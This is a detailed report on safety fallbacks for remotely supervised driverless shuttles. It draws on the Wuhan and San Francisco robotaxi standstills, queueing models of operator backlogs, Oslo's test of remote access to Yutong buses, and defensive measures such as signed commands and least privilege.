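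A slow stop is a poor choice for a shuttle that cannot steer by itself, because the shuttle can leave its line on a bend. If the wheels straighten on a bend with a radius of 50 metres and the shuttle brakes at 2.4 m/s², it ends up 13 centimetres off its line if it was travelling at 15 km/h and 2.1 metres off at 30 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² would reduce the larger error to 34 centimetres but would be harder on the passengers.

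Even after a gentle stop, other vehicles may hit the vehicle from behind, as happened to stalled robotaxis in Wuhan. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in the lane less dangerous in town than on a motorway, because the difference in speed is smaller, but they still want the operator to move the car aside if possible. Moving it can make the situation worse if the connection fails again halfway, and may also confuse other drivers who expected the car to stay put.

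A stopped vehicle can do harm without a collision. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of such cases, mostly involving robotaxis. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in 2026 and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way. Many shuttles have no steering wheel, so an ambulance crew blocked by one would have to wait for someone who knows how to move it.

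Pulling over usually leaves the lane clear, but Tandon and colleagues record that several robotaxis in Austin pulled over as intended during severe weather in 2024 and still partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. A shuttle company can map suitable stopping places along a fixed route in advance, but a delivery van may be parked in one when a shuttle needs it. If a network failure affects several shuttles, they may also need the same bay. Kröger and Brettin warn of this shortage of space for fleets in general.

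A stored path is more useful in roadworks, where there may be no kerb to pull up to. In the test by Majstorovic and colleagues, the operator marked six or seven points over the roughly 60 metres. The software joined them into a smooth path and set the speed, the vehicle checked the result, and the operator approved it. While the vehicle followed the path, it recalculated the stopping manoeuvre at every time step, so it always had an up-to-date way to stop without further commands.

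The vehicle treated the connection as lost after 80 milliseconds, during which it moves 11 centimetres at 5 km/h. The researchers tested this reaction during development, and no emergency stop occurred on the day of the demonstration. They used a private mobile network. On a public one, an 80-millisecond limit could stop a shuttle when it switches radio cells as normal. In half a second, the shuttle would travel only 70 centimetres at this speed, so a longer timeout makes more sense.

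At higher speeds, the stored path becomes harder to keep safe. In a related concept from the Technical University of Munich, the remote driver always keeps a clear corridor ahead of the vehicle that is long enough for it to stop in. A shuttle that travels at 30 km/h and brakes at 2.4 m/s² needs a corridor of at least 14.5 metres, plus the distance it covers before the timeout expires. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* objects that a driver may be unable to keep a long corridor free among parked cars and construction barriers, or may have to drive unreasonably slowly. With a short corridor, the vehicle has to brake almost as hard as in an emergency stop.

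People can also step into the corridor after the connection has failed. Brettin and colleagues similarly argue that a path an operator approves during remote assistance is acceptable partly because the operator can watch the vehicle and stop it, which is no longer possible once the connection fails. The shuttle should therefore follow a stored path only as far as it can detect people and obstacles by itself.

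Continuing to the next stop is the most comfortable option for passengers, who can then get off at a familiar place. The automated driving system must be inside its domain and in good enough condition to drive, but a minor fault does not have to rule out this option. Blackman (2020), in *Four ways to keep driverless shuttles on the road*, describes a Bosch-led research project in which a shuttle with a partly blocked sensor slows down or avoids the parts of the route it cannot see.

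A shuttle that loses its connection near the end of the roadworks could combine two fallbacks by following the stored path past the last barrier and then driving itself to the next stop. If its sensors could not reliably detect workers beside the path, it should brake at once, because braking from walking pace is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### If it can pull over, why drive it remotely?

A vehicle that can find a safe place and stop there by itself seems capable of driving itself altogether. Brettin and colleagues largely agree, acknowledging that their proposal amounts to Level 4 automation because no human is there to take over if the stop goes wrong. This weakens one of the main arguments for remote driving, which companies often present as a way to avoid the difficulties of Level 4. The acknowledgment is notable because one of the researchers works for Vay, which develops and operates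 remotely driven vehicles.

However, stopping is simpler than completing the journey. A shuttle driving through roadworks has to interpret temporary signs, work out whether a worker is waving it on and give way to oncoming traffic, whereas a shuttle that is stopping may only have to follow a short path without hitting anything. Excessive caution is also less of a problem when stopping. A shuttle that mistakes a plastic sheet for a solid object cannot continue, but it can still stop safely in front of the sheet.

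Whether this helps depends on why the vehicle needed a remote driver. If the only way past a van crosses a solid line, the shuttle's sensors and steering still work, and it may be able to pull over without difficulty. If heavy rain has blinded its sensors, the shuttle lacks the information it needs either to drive on or to pull over. The example of a vehicle that can stop safely in rain but cannot drive itself therefore assumes that its sensors still work well enough for the simpler task of stopping.

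The cost of the fallback also depends on the vehicle. An automated shuttle already carries most of the necessary equipment, but its developers would have to keep that equipment running during remote driving and prove that the stopping function works in more places. An ordinary minibus has no such equipment, and adding it would use up much of the money that a company hoped to save by choosing remote driving over automation.

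Brettin and colleagues point out that BSI's guide to remote operation requires vehicles to have enough self-driving capability to stop safely. According to the guide, stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. Germany's 2025 ordinance allows simpler functions, which lowers the cost of remote driving but makes safety depend more on the choice of route and speed.

The objection is therefore strongest against driving a shuttle remotely along its whole route at 30 km/h, and much weaker against a short, slow drive past roadworks. At 5 km/h, with a half-second timeout and gentle braking, the shuttle travels only about a metre without a remote driver before it stops.

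## Whole fleets at a standstill: Wuhan and San Francisco

When one shuttle is stranded, a control centre can give it an operator's full attention and send somebody out on foot. If every shuttle in town stops at once, there are too few staff to do this for each one. Shuttle fleets are still too small to provide an example, so both cases here involve robotaxis, which are driverless cars that passengers book by phone. In Wuhan, in central China, at least 100 robotaxis stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026. In San Francisco, a power cut on 20 December 2025 left robotaxis blocking junctions across the city.

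Robotaxis drive faster than shuttles and use roads that no shuttle would, such as elevated ring roads. But one control centre and one back end serve many robotaxis, an arrangement that shuttle companies hope will save them labour. A fault in the control centre or the back end can affect all the vehicles at once.

### The evening in Wuhan

The Wuhan cars belong to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, which had hundreds of them in the city, according to AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Police began receiving reports at 20:57 that Apollo Go cars were blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. The figure of at least 100 comes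 from a traffic officer in a video quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. He called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. In Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Lu says that after about half an hour a recorded voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Information Age reports that another passenger spent more than 90 minutes on an overpass among dump trucks. Everyone the passenger reached by phone promised that a specialist was on the way, and the company cancelled the order after 10.30 p.m.

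The emergency button in the cars worked for some passengers but not others. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the button and reached an agent within about 15 seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and left. Another passenger pressed the button several times, was cut off each time, and got an answer only after calling the ordinary service number more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

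Opening the door was of little use to passengers stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some stayed in their seats and called the police. The police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

Lu's car eventually left the main carriageway after the emergency system had responded. Its steering and brakes evidently still worked, so it could have left the traffic lane much earlier if it had been able to move on its own or if somebody had been able to help.

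### What is known about the cause

The police announced a preliminary finding of "system malfunction" without identifying the system. On 2 April, the city's transport office promised to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily reported that by early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

More than 100 cars stopped in different parts of the city on the same evening, so the stops almost certainly had a common cause rather than separate faults. It could have been the mobile network, the back end, a software update or a stop command sent by mistake, and a bystander could not have told which.

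The recorded message and the agent's explanation both point to a problem with the connection. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that, in his opinion as an outside expert, a breakdown between the cars and the back end was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the cars stopped where they were because they had lost contact with the cloud, but names no source.

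At least one passenger's emergency call from inside a stopped car got through within seconds, so the mobile network was probably not down everywhere. If the call button used the same radio as the rest of the car, a fault in the back end fits the evidence better than a fault in the network. This is an inference that Baidu's records could disprove.

If the cars did stop because they lost contact with their back end, they may have worked as designed. Their designers would then have treated a lost connection as a problem for one car, which stops and waits for help from a control centre with few other cars to deal with. A fault in the back end leaves all the cars needing help at once and also cuts them off from it.

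### Permits and new rules in China

In late April, unnamed people told Bloomberg that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles. Companies could not expand their fleets, start new trials or move into new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which carried the report. Existing services elsewhere continued. According to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*, Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension, and three ministries did not respond to questions.

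Bloomberg's sources later said that some cities had resumed issuing permits after a national safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). The evidence for the freeze itself still comes from anonymous sources.

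In Wuhan, Apollo Go cars reappeared on the streets in July, some with safety drivers. By August, passengers could book them again in a few outer districts, away from the busiest roads.

China has since adopted a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It specifies when and how a vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The standard applies to vehicle categories M, which includes buses, and N, so it should cover many shuttles. Officials began drafting it in 2025, before the Wuhan stoppage.

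Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) describes an early draft that let remote assistants help with situations the system could not handle, such as collisions and malfunctions, and required monitoring of communications. The June draft required Level 4 systems to manage risks without relying on remote assistance for driving, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). 数智研究社 reports that this requirement also applies when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. A vehicle that stopped in a fast lane and waited for a response from the cloud would have difficulty meeting it.

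A draft Chinese traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations during automated driving, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If that includes illegal stopping, a shuttle's manufacturer could be responsible for a stop that began with a fault on the operator's server.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

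The San Francisco stoppage began with a fire at an electricity substation. According to Smart Cities Dive, the power cut started at 1.09 p.m. on a Saturday and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, where Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying passengers.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes a company statement that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote operator a request to confirm that they had interpreted the situation correctly. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than operators could answer them, and the cars waited in the road.

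Fortune reported that a Mission District resident counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his flat. Some robotaxis blocked others, so a car could remain stuck even after receiving its answer. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Fortune reported that Waymo operated only hundreds of cars in the city. SFCTA may have counted each stoppage separately, including repeat stoppages by the same car. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, and police or other emergency workers did this themselves at least twice. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the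 power cut.

### The criticism and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He told Fortune that the standstill was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when robotaxis could block the roads that rescuers need.

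Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, considered three explanations for the standstill before Waymo published its own. The power cut might have taken down the cars' connection. The cars might have stayed connected but rejected everything the operators proposed. Or Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's statement about a backlog supports an explanation based on too many requests, but it does not show how well the company managed them.

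Smith also questions whether these stops count as a minimal risk condition. He argues that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, its automation may be closer to Level 3, which relies on a person to take over. He wants the international definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard for the stop. A shuttle company can likewise ask whether its own vehicles' stops would still be acceptable if remote staff took half an hour to answer.

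Waymo apologised at a hearing before San Francisco's supervisors on 2 March 2026. Its representatives said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency services. One response took almost an hour. City officials objected that clearing driverless cars was not their job, and Waymo agreed that it had relied too much on first responders.

The company had already announced a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also promised better training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. But it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many operators its fleet had, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without this information, the city cannot judge whether a similar power cut would cause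 another jam.

### How the backlog grows

A backlog forms when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose a control centre can answer 20 requests a minute but receives 40. The backlog grows by 20 cars a minute, so after 10 minutes 200 cars are waiting. If the operators take requests in order, the newest car waits about 10 minutes while they deal with the other 200.

If *λ* requests arrive per minute and the operators can answer *μ*, the backlog after *t* minutes and the wait for a new request are

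*Q* = (*λ* − *μ*)*t* and *W* = *Q*/*μ*.

With these numbers, each minute of the surge adds a minute to the wait. If arrivals fall to 5 a minute after the first 10 minutes, the operators need another 13 minutes to clear the backlog.

The backlog's growth soon slows, because a car sends no new requests while it waits. Suppose the 40 requests a minute come from 400 cars, each of which requests help once every 10 minutes of driving. When 100 cars are waiting, the other 300 send 30 requests a minute. When 200 are waiting, the other 200 send 20 a minute, which is as many as the operators can answer, so the backlog stops growing.

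| Minutes since the surge began | Waiting, if 40 requests keep arriving each minute | Waiting, if stopped cars send no new requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 100 | 79 |
| 10 | 200 | 126 |
| 20 | 400 | 173 |
| 30 | 600 | 190 |

In the middle column, the backlog equals the whole fleet after 20 minutes and then exceeds it, which is impossible. In the last column, the backlog levels off at 200, with half the fleet standing in the road and each request taking about 10 minutes to answer.

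This makes the problem easy to underestimate from the control room. Once the backlog has levelled off, 20 requests come in each minute and 20 answers go out, so the figures look balanced. The supervisor should watch the number of stationary vehicles and the age of the oldest request, because anyone watching only the count of new requests would think the surge was over.

In the model, a car moves off as soon as it gets its answer, which makes the operators' work easier than it would be in practice. If another robotaxi is blocking the car, it stays where it is despite the time the operator has spent on it, and it may need a new answer later, when the scene has changed.

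### How many vehicles one operator can serve

If dealing with a request takes *h* minutes and a vehicle drives for *D* minutes between requests, one operator can serve at most

*n* = (*D* + *h*)/*h*

vehicles without a growing backlog. Suppose each request takes half a minute, so the 20 answers a minute in the example need 10 operators. The fleet of 400 then has 40 cars per operator. If each car normally needs help once every 100 minutes, an operator could in theory serve about 200, and the 10 operators are busy only a fifth of the time. In the power cut, each car asks every 10 minutes and the limit falls to 21.

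The control room would look far overstaffed in an ordinary week but have only half the people it needed in a power cut. An average ratio of vehicles to operators is therefore of little use unless the company also gives the number of requests it expects on a bad day. The upper limit is also too high for daily use, because requests arrive unevenly and, if an operator is busy every second, nobody is free to handle a passenger emergency.

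The few ratios from shuttle services, such as Eiheiji's three carts per supervisor, are much lower, but they mainly reflect how many vehicles one person can watch. An operator who only answers requests can handle more vehicles, but how many depends on how often requests come in.

A hypothetical fleet of ten shuttles runs on a circular route that takes 20 minutes and has four traffic lights. If the lights fail and every shuttle asks a remote operator for help at every light, two requests arrive per minute. An operator who needs 45 seconds for each can answer only 1.3 per minute. On average, three or four shuttles are waiting, each for about two and a half minutes, so a lap takes about half an hour. The delay inconveniences passengers, but a second operator would solve the problem.

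A single company could also supervise ten towns from one control centre. Suppose each town's ten shuttles normally need about a third of one operator's attention, and a power cut in one town raises its need to one and a half operators. Five operators could then cover all ten towns, whereas a single operator working only for the affected town could not cope. Sharing operators therefore works well for local problems. But if all ten towns also share a back end, one fault can stop 100 shuttles, about as many vehicles as stopped in Wuhan.

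### Two kinds of shortage

If the reports about Wuhan are right, the cars lost a service they depended on. Extra operators would not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars while the connection was down. Going by Waymo's account, the requests in San Francisco did get through but then waited for a person, so a second mobile network would not have shortened the wait.

Tech Brew (2026) treats both stoppages as evidence that central cloud systems make robotaxis vulnerable. This fits the reported cause in Wuhan but does not explain San Francisco, where the bottleneck was people. Buying more servers would therefore have protected a company only against a stoppage like Wuhan's.

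Wuhan also ran short of staff, though at a later stage, when passengers phoned customer service and the agents could not keep up. This queue is worse than the one in the example because a stopped car sends one request and waits, while a passenger who gets no answer hangs up and calls again, perhaps 20 times. The number of calls therefore rises as the service gets slower.

The two shortages can also occur together. If a power cut takes down phone masts as well as traffic lights, some shuttles will send more requests than usual while others cannot send any.

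### Asking less often and answering in a better order

Most of the San Francisco requests probably had almost the same answer: the power was out, and the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop. A control centre can give that answer once for a whole district, and Waymo's software update appears to work in a similar way. In the example, halving the number of requests has the same effect on the queue as doubling the number of operators.

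The risk is that one wrong answer then reaches every vehicle. If someone marks the wrong district, shuttles may treat lights that are only hard to see as dead. Each vehicle should still check that the traffic light it faces is dark and that the junction is clear. There should also be evidence that crossing with fewer checks is safe. Even if all 7,000 crossings had passed without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at the 95% confidence level. A small town's shuttles could make that many crossings within days.

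Ranking requests by urgency greatly reduces the wait for urgent ones, though it does not shorten the queue. Suppose 2 of the 40 requests each minute are urgent, for example because a passenger is ill or a vehicle is blocking an ambulance. If operators always take these first, they can answer them almost at once, while the newest ordinary request waits about 11 minutes instead of 10.

How urgent it is to move a stopped vehicle depends partly on what it is blocking. Smith notes that some cars may need to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if the software treats each car as a separate case. A shuttle can report its position in the junction and whether it has passengers, and the control centre can see which shuttles are stuck behind it. Drivers of other vehicles cannot alert the control centre this way, so the fire service needs a phone number that someone answers.

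### Taking vehicles off the road in time

The queue calculation supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. With 400 cars on the road, the operators can keep only 200 moving. If the company parks the other 200 at the start, the same number of cars keep moving and far fewer stand in junctions. The parked cars should stay at the kerb at first, because driving to the depot would take them through more dark junctions and generate more requests.

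A company can decide in advance when to reduce service. It might stop sending out shuttles when the oldest request has waited two minutes, and take every second shuttle out of service at its next stop when the wait reaches five minutes. The person on duty then doesn't have to weigh passengers' complaints against the risk of a jam.

If the back end fails, the control centre can no longer direct the shuttles, so they must already have their instructions on board. While the connection works, the back end can assign each shuttle a different place to stop and update these assignments as the shuttles move. Shuttles that lose contact at the same time will then not all head for the same lay-by.

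The shuttles also need to restart one after another. If a brief server fault stops 30 shuttles that need a supervisor's release under German law, and one supervisor takes two minutes to release each one, the last shuttle sets off an hour later. The supervisor should start with the shuttles that are blocking traffic, and the company should have trained assistants it can call in.

Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, wants regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reported. Shuttle companies could run a simpler rehearsal before opening a route by cutting the back end's connection while the shuttles are running empty and timing how long it takes to get them all moving again.

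### Reaching the vehicles and the passengers

The promise that staff would arrive within five minutes may have been realistic for one broken-down car. Suppose 100 cars stop, the company has ten recovery crews, and each crew needs 15 minutes to reach and move a car. Clearing all the cars would take two and a half hours. To finish within half an hour, the company would need 50 crews, which a business is unlikely to keep on standby.

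A shuttle company has an easier task because its vehicles are on a known route, but with ten shuttles and two field operators, it would still take 75 minutes to get the last one moving. Kongsberg's five-minute rule suited a single shuttle. For a larger fleet, an authority could ask how long it takes to reach the last shuttle when they all stop.

Nearby firefighters and bus drivers could help if they knew how to move a shuttle. A company could train them but should not count on them, because an event that stops the shuttles may keep them busy elsewhere. Smith argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are already subsidising automated vehicles with their work. If a town agrees to help, the contract should include payment.

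Moving the passengers is more urgent than moving the vehicles. On a quiet street, a shuttle can usually let passengers out next to a pavement. On a bridge or in the middle lane, passengers need someone to tell them whether to stay or leave. Some passengers in Wuhan could open the door but did not dare get out. Doors should work without a connection, and the shuttle should carry recorded instructions for each part of the route, including directions to the nearest safe place.

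Emergency calls need a separate path all the way to the person who answers. If the button in the cabin depends on the same back end as the shuttle, it may fail in the same event that makes passengers press it. A separate modem on another mobile network avoids this, provided the call also bypasses the company's servers. The people who answer should not also have to release manoeuvres or handle refunds. If nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds, the system should forward the call to the public emergency number and send the shuttle's position, because a passenger on a ring road in the dark may not know where the vehicle has stopped.

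## Unauthorised access: Oslo's test of connected buses

The standstill in Wuhan was probably an accident, but somebody with the right access could stop a fleet on purpose. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus county, tested two electric buses for such access. These were ordinary buses with drivers, but the result also matters for driverless shuttles, which rely on the same kind of mobile connection for much more and have nobody on board who could take over.

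### Two buses in a mine

Ruter tested two buses in a disused mine at Sandvika, west of Oslo, where the rock blocked external signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. A photograph of the test published by the Associated Press dates from 14 August.

The manufacturer could send over-the-air software updates to the Yutong bus by mobile network. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the network also gave access, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, the manufacturer could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter reported no shutdown in the mine and no misuse on the road.

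The VDL bus could not receive updates this way, and Ruter called it "not that interesting". The bus was three years older, so the comparison does not show that Dutch buses are safer than Chinese ones.

Ruter's experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software update platform that lists Yutong as a customer. The platform's provider has since fixed them. Ruter does not explain whether an intruder could have used them to reach a bus. But the discovery points to a further risk, that an outsider could take control of the update system of a manufacturer that has no wish to harm its customers.

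Ruter first reported that the buses' cameras had no internet connection and so could not leak pictures. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) corrects this. The cameras do send images over the internet, through a system fitted later, but only to the bus operators. Before the correction, the Danish transport company Movia had cited the offline cameras as the reason nobody could steer the bus remotely. Movia's conclusion is probably right, since Ruter also found that the buses cannot be operated remotely, but the cameras were a poor reason for it, because a command can do harm even if its sender sees nothing.

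The Yutong bus was fairly easy to isolate because its systems are only loosely connected to each other and there is a single route from outside to the critical functions. By June 2026, Ruter could monitor incoming signals and delay them before they reached the bus. It was also developing firewalls under local control, writing stricter security requirements into its tenders and planning tests on more vehicles. The delay gives Ruter time to inspect an update, but faults hidden in vehicle software are hard to find. Using that time to try each update on one bus before letting it through to the other hundred or so would help more.

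### Yutong's reply

Yutong called remote interference "technically impossible", according to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute. The company said its update system has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said it sends updates only with the operator's approval and only for comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

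This contradicts Ruter on the most important point. An electric bus cannot move without battery power, so access to the power supply is enough to stop it, even if the steering is protected. Neither company has published enough technical detail to settle the dispute. Ruter did examine a bus, though, and had little to gain from finding a fault in a fleet it had just bought.

In routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025), Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, says its staff update buses in person, after the operator has agreed in writing. Pelican introduced this procedure earlier that year. It says an operator who is still worried can unplug the SIM card, and the bus will drive as before.

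### Denmark and Britain

Movia had more at stake than Ruter. In November 2025, Yutong had built 262 of the 613 electric buses that Movia needed for a weekday's service, according to *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a note by Copenhagen's finance administration (Økonomiforvaltningen) for the city's politicians. Movia had asked the Danish civil protection agency about the risk in August, before Ruter published its results.

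The agency rated the threat of cyber espionage against the transport sector as very high but knew of no case in which anyone had remotely deactivated an electric bus. It advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component used in many buses could allow an attack on part or all of the fleet. A component from any country could create this risk.

Movia then commissioned an assessment from the consultancy EY, published on 16 September 2026. EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, so its finding does not contradict Ruter's. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported later that month, in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, that Movia still planned to tighten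 its security. Movia wanted clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting.

In Britain, the government took more than six months to reach a conclusion. On 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords said he understood that officials had confirmed the flaw. The minister replied that they were still looking into it, according to Westminster Brief. RSIS writes that the inquiry had ended five days earlier with a finding in line with Ruter's, which conflicts with the minister's answer.

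The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, gave the outcome in a letter to Parliament's Transport Committee dated 22 May. Yutong had built just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses, and staff installed updates to these buses in a workshop or garage, not remotely. Officials considered that consistent with the government's security expectations, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026).

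That describes how people update the buses, not what the connection allows. If an operator can still unplug a SIM card, the bus still has one. A workshop rule restricts only the staff who follow it, not an intruder who uses the mobile connection. Singapore's government seems to have recognised this gap. In *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets*, Siow (2026) told parliament that manufacturers had assured the government their buses had no remote command functions, and that the transport authority had decided to have the claim checked independently.

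### What is possible and what is likely

Ruter showed that someone could probably stop a bus. A risk assessment also has to cover who would want to, whether they could do it without being caught, and how much damage it would cause.

*Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), from Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet), judged it unlikely that Chinese actors would carry out direct cyberattacks on their own country's vehicle brands. They have a commercial reason not to. In 2025, Yutong earned 21.1 billion yuan from buses sold abroad and 15.4 billion from those sold at home, and one proven case of sabotage could ruin its export business. But this reason would matter less in a war or a serious trade conflict, and it does not deter a criminal who breaks into the update system.

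The ministry worries more about supplier concentration. Without new measures, it expects buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation to make up about 60% of the fleet by 2033. An attack on one supplier could then stop a large share of the country's buses. A supplier could also cause trouble by withholding parts or service.

Buying from several manufacturers makes a town less likely to lose its whole fleet to an intruder, but more likely to lose part of it. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one manufacturer's update system. A town with a single make of vehicle then has a 1% chance of losing its whole fleet. If it divides the fleet equally between two makes with independent update systems, it has about a 2% chance of losing half and a 0.01% chance of losing everything. The expected loss is the same, but a complete standstill is a hundred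 times less likely. A component shared by both makes would cancel much of this benefit, as the Danish agency's warning implies.

If a town with ten shuttles ran two makes, it would need two sets of spare parts, two training courses and possibly two kinds of control desk. It would probably do better to keep a few ordinary buses in reserve.

### Why a shuttle is more exposed

If a connected bus loses power in traffic, its driver can usually steer it to the side, put out a warning triangle and tell the passengers what to do. In a driverless shuttle, the vehicle and the control centre must do all of this, and an intruder may have interfered with both.

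A Yutong bus drives normally with its SIM card removed, but a shuttle with no connection has no supervisor and, under German law, must stop. The company therefore cannot protect a shuttle by disconnecting it and has to secure the connection instead.

Ruter compares the functions of today's buses with those of a 2016 car and expects the risk to grow with driver assistance and automation. In an automated shuttle, software steers and brakes, so anyone who can replace the software can influence the driving. The control centre also needs live pictures and a way to release manoeuvres, which creates paths into the vehicle that an ordinary bus does not have.

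Sjöberg (2026) reports in *Førerløse biler med teknologi fra Kina på vej til København* that driverless vehicles with Chinese technology are due to come to Copenhagen, and that worries about espionage and road safety remain.

### Who could interfere

The Oslo debate was mainly about the manufacturer, but a shuttle company has to consider at least three other kinds of intruder.

| Who | What they could reach | Most useful defences |
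|---|---|---|
| An outsider on the radio link | The messages of shuttles nearby | Mutual authentication; signed, time-limited commands |
| An intruder in the back end | Every shuttle that the servers can command | Separate networks; signing keys kept off the servers; checks on board |
| A supplier with legitimate access | The software of every vehicle of one model | Least privilege; two-person approval; trial of updates on one vehicle |
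| An insider at the desk | The shuttles assigned to that desk | Least privilege; two-person approval; logging; checks on board |

The outsider is the easiest to keep out, because modern encryption is strong and countries such as Germany require it on these links. Encryption does not stop the other three, who have either broken into a trusted computer or been given access by the company. They can also affect more vehicles at once.

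### Proving who sent a command

With mutual authentication, the vehicle and the control centre each prove their identity with a secret key before they exchange anything else. On most websites, only the server does this. A shuttle needs both checks because someone posing as the vehicle could show the operator a false picture, and the operator might then approve a manoeuvre that endangers people.

Each command also needs a digital signature. The sender's computer calculates it from the text of the command and a secret key, and the shuttle checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes the command on the way, the check fails.

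A signature does not prevent someone from recording a genuine command and sending it again later. The command should therefore name the shuttle, carry a number that the shuttle accepts only once, and expire after a few seconds. Its lifetime *L* has to satisfy

*L* > *d* + *ε*,

where *d* is the longest normal delay on the network and *ε* is the largest difference between the two clocks. If both are half a second, the command has to remain valid for more than one second. A lifetime of five seconds would leave plenty of margin, but in that time a cyclist riding at 18 km/h covers 25 metres, so the shuttle still has to check the road.

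If the servers sign the commands, an intruder who controls the servers can sign false ones. If a key at the operator's desk signs them and the servers only pass them on, the intruder can delay or delete commands but cannot forge them. The shuttle should sign its video as well, or the intruder could mislead the operator with false video.

### Limiting what each person can do

Separate networks keep a break-in from spreading. The passengers' Wi-Fi and the ticket machine don't need a path to the brakes, and the control room doesn't need to share a network with the office e-mail. Ruter could isolate its Yutong bus because the bus had only one path to guard. A shuttle will have more, but its designers can still route them all through one gateway that the transport company controls.

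Least privilege means that every account has only the rights its user needs. An employee who looks after passengers can open the doors but not release a manoeuvre, and a supplier can read fault reports but not change software. If five operators look after two shuttles each, a thief with one operator's account can stop two shuttles instead of ten. In an emergency like the one in San Francisco, however, operators have to take over each other's vehicles. The company therefore needs a quick way to extend their rights, which an intruder may also try to use.

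Two-person approval suits rare actions with wide effects, such as installing an update, issuing a new key or sending a command to the whole fleet. It would be a nuisance for routine actions such as releasing a shuttle from behind a van. One person should be able to stop a single shuttle at once, because waiting for a colleague would be dangerous if somebody were in front of it, but a command to stop all the shuttles can wait the few seconds that a second person needs. Two-person approval protects against a single dishonest or careless employee, but it fails if one administrator controls both accounts or if the second person approves everything without looking.

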